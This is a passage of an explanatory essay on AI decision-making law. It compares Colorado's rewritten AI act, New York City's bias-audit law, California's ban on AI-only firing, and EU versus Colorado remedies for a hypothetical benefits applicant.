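### Arguments over the Colorado rewrite

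Those who preferred the shorter act have a reasonable case. A duty to take care against discrimination is hard to plan for when the law does not fix how much testing is enough, and a yearly assessment can turn into paperwork that nobody reads. The new duties are more concrete. For example, a regulator can check whether a refused applicant received an explanation within 30 days. Discrimination also remains illegal, and the act states that using AI is no defence against a claim. The act divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and it voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for discrimination the other caused.

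Hatherley feared that organisations would use disclosure to escape blame. The act addresses that fear, because complying with its notice duties does not excuse a breach of any other law.

The case against the rewrite is that it dropped the duties that worked without any effort from the people affected, whereas a right to review helps only those who ask for it. A discrimination claim is also of little use to the applicant with the missing email, because the system's mistake had nothing to do with her race or sex.

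Enforcement is another weakness. People cannot sue under the act, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, if he thinks an organisation can fix a violation, he must usually give it 60 days to do so before he takes action. The act covers most large employers, landlords and lenders in the state. For the budget year that began in July 2026, legislators gave his department $46,190 for this work, on the assumption that it would need the equivalent of one extra employee working two days a week.

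The law's requirements also depend on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The statute requires the explanation to describe the decision and the AI's role, but no longer the main reasons for the decision. The draft rules that Duane Morris described would partly restore this by requiring the explanation to include the main factors behind the system's output. Until the rules are final, a deployer cannot be sure what its letters must contain.

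xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added to the uncertainty by challenging the 2024 act in federal court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the 2024 act over the summer, and also mentions an executive order by President Trump against state AI laws. Neither the 2024 act nor its replacement currently protects people in Colorado in practice, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the lawsuit, which was still pending when Polis signed the replacement, could delay the new act too.

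### Notice with an audit in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to notify job candidates at least ten business days before using an automated tool to screen them. An independent auditor must also have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

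impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. The audit is in effect another disclosure, although more informative than a label. It also measures only bias between groups, so a tool that chose candidates at random would have excellent ratios despite being useless.

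Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a conclusion reached by other means. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets that test, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

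In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's complaints line never reached the right department. Colorado also lets the organisation that uses a system judge first whether it meets the law's threshold, and the state's enforcement budget is small, so New York's experience is a reason to expect patchy compliance there.

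### California's ban on firing by AI alone

In September 2026, California adopted a ban on letting AI alone decide to fire a worker. An employer cannot comply just by telling the worker that AI made the decision. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Senate Bill 7, a broader bill on AI at work, partly because it would have required notices even for harmless tools. The ban avoids that problem by covering only one high-stakes decision.

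It has the same weak point as Article 22 before *SCHUFA*, because an employer can have a manager sign each dismissal without a real review. A rule like Colorado's definition of meaningful review, which requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence, would make this harder. So would giving the worker a right to see what the manager considered.

### The benefits appeal under EU and Colorado law

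Neither law would give the applicant much today. If the agency were in the EU, she would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and on whatever reasons and appeals national law provides. In Colorado she would have to wait until January, and even then the act might not bind a public agency. It covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado" without stating whether that includes the state's own departments. If it excluded them, the mention of public benefits would apply to almost no one but private contractors, which is a good argument for including them.

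| What she could get | EU | Colorado, if the act binds the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the AI system | From December 2027, or by August 2030 for an older system | From January 2027, possibly only through a public notice |
| An explanation | The AI's role and the main elements of the ruling, perhaps already | The ruling and the AI's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong facts | Already, under the GDPR | On request, after a refusal |
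| A fresh look by a person | Under the GDPR if the ruling counts as automated, otherwise under national law | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |
| An assessment before the agency uses the system | From December 2027, or by August 2030 for an older system | Not required |
| A way to enforce her rights | A complaint to an authority, or a court claim under the GDPR | Only through the attorney general |

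Colorado's rules suit the case of the missing email fairly well. After the refusal, the applicant could ask which types and sources of personal data the system had used. If the answer listed her claim form and payroll records but no correspondence from her employer, she would have a strong hint about what went wrong. A reviewer would then have to consider the email as relevant primary evidence and could reverse the ruling. This would depend on her knowing that she could ask, and on the agency accepting that a second look was commercially reasonable, which is an odd test for a public body.

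In the EU, an explanation under Article 86 should show that the ruling depended on her working hours, which would also lead her to the email. The impact assessment might have helped her earlier if the agency had tested the system on old appeals and found that it missed attachments. But if the agency already uses the system, it may not have to do the assessment until 2030.

The laws offer less to an applicant who left her job to care for a dying friend. Colorado's right of correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so she could not use it to remove the system's assessment that her reason was inadequate. A human reviewer in Colorado could disagree with that assessment, as could the officer in the EU, who must have authority to override the system once Article 26 applies. But both laws allow the system to recommend whether she had good cause, and allow the officer to read that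 recommendation before forming his own view.
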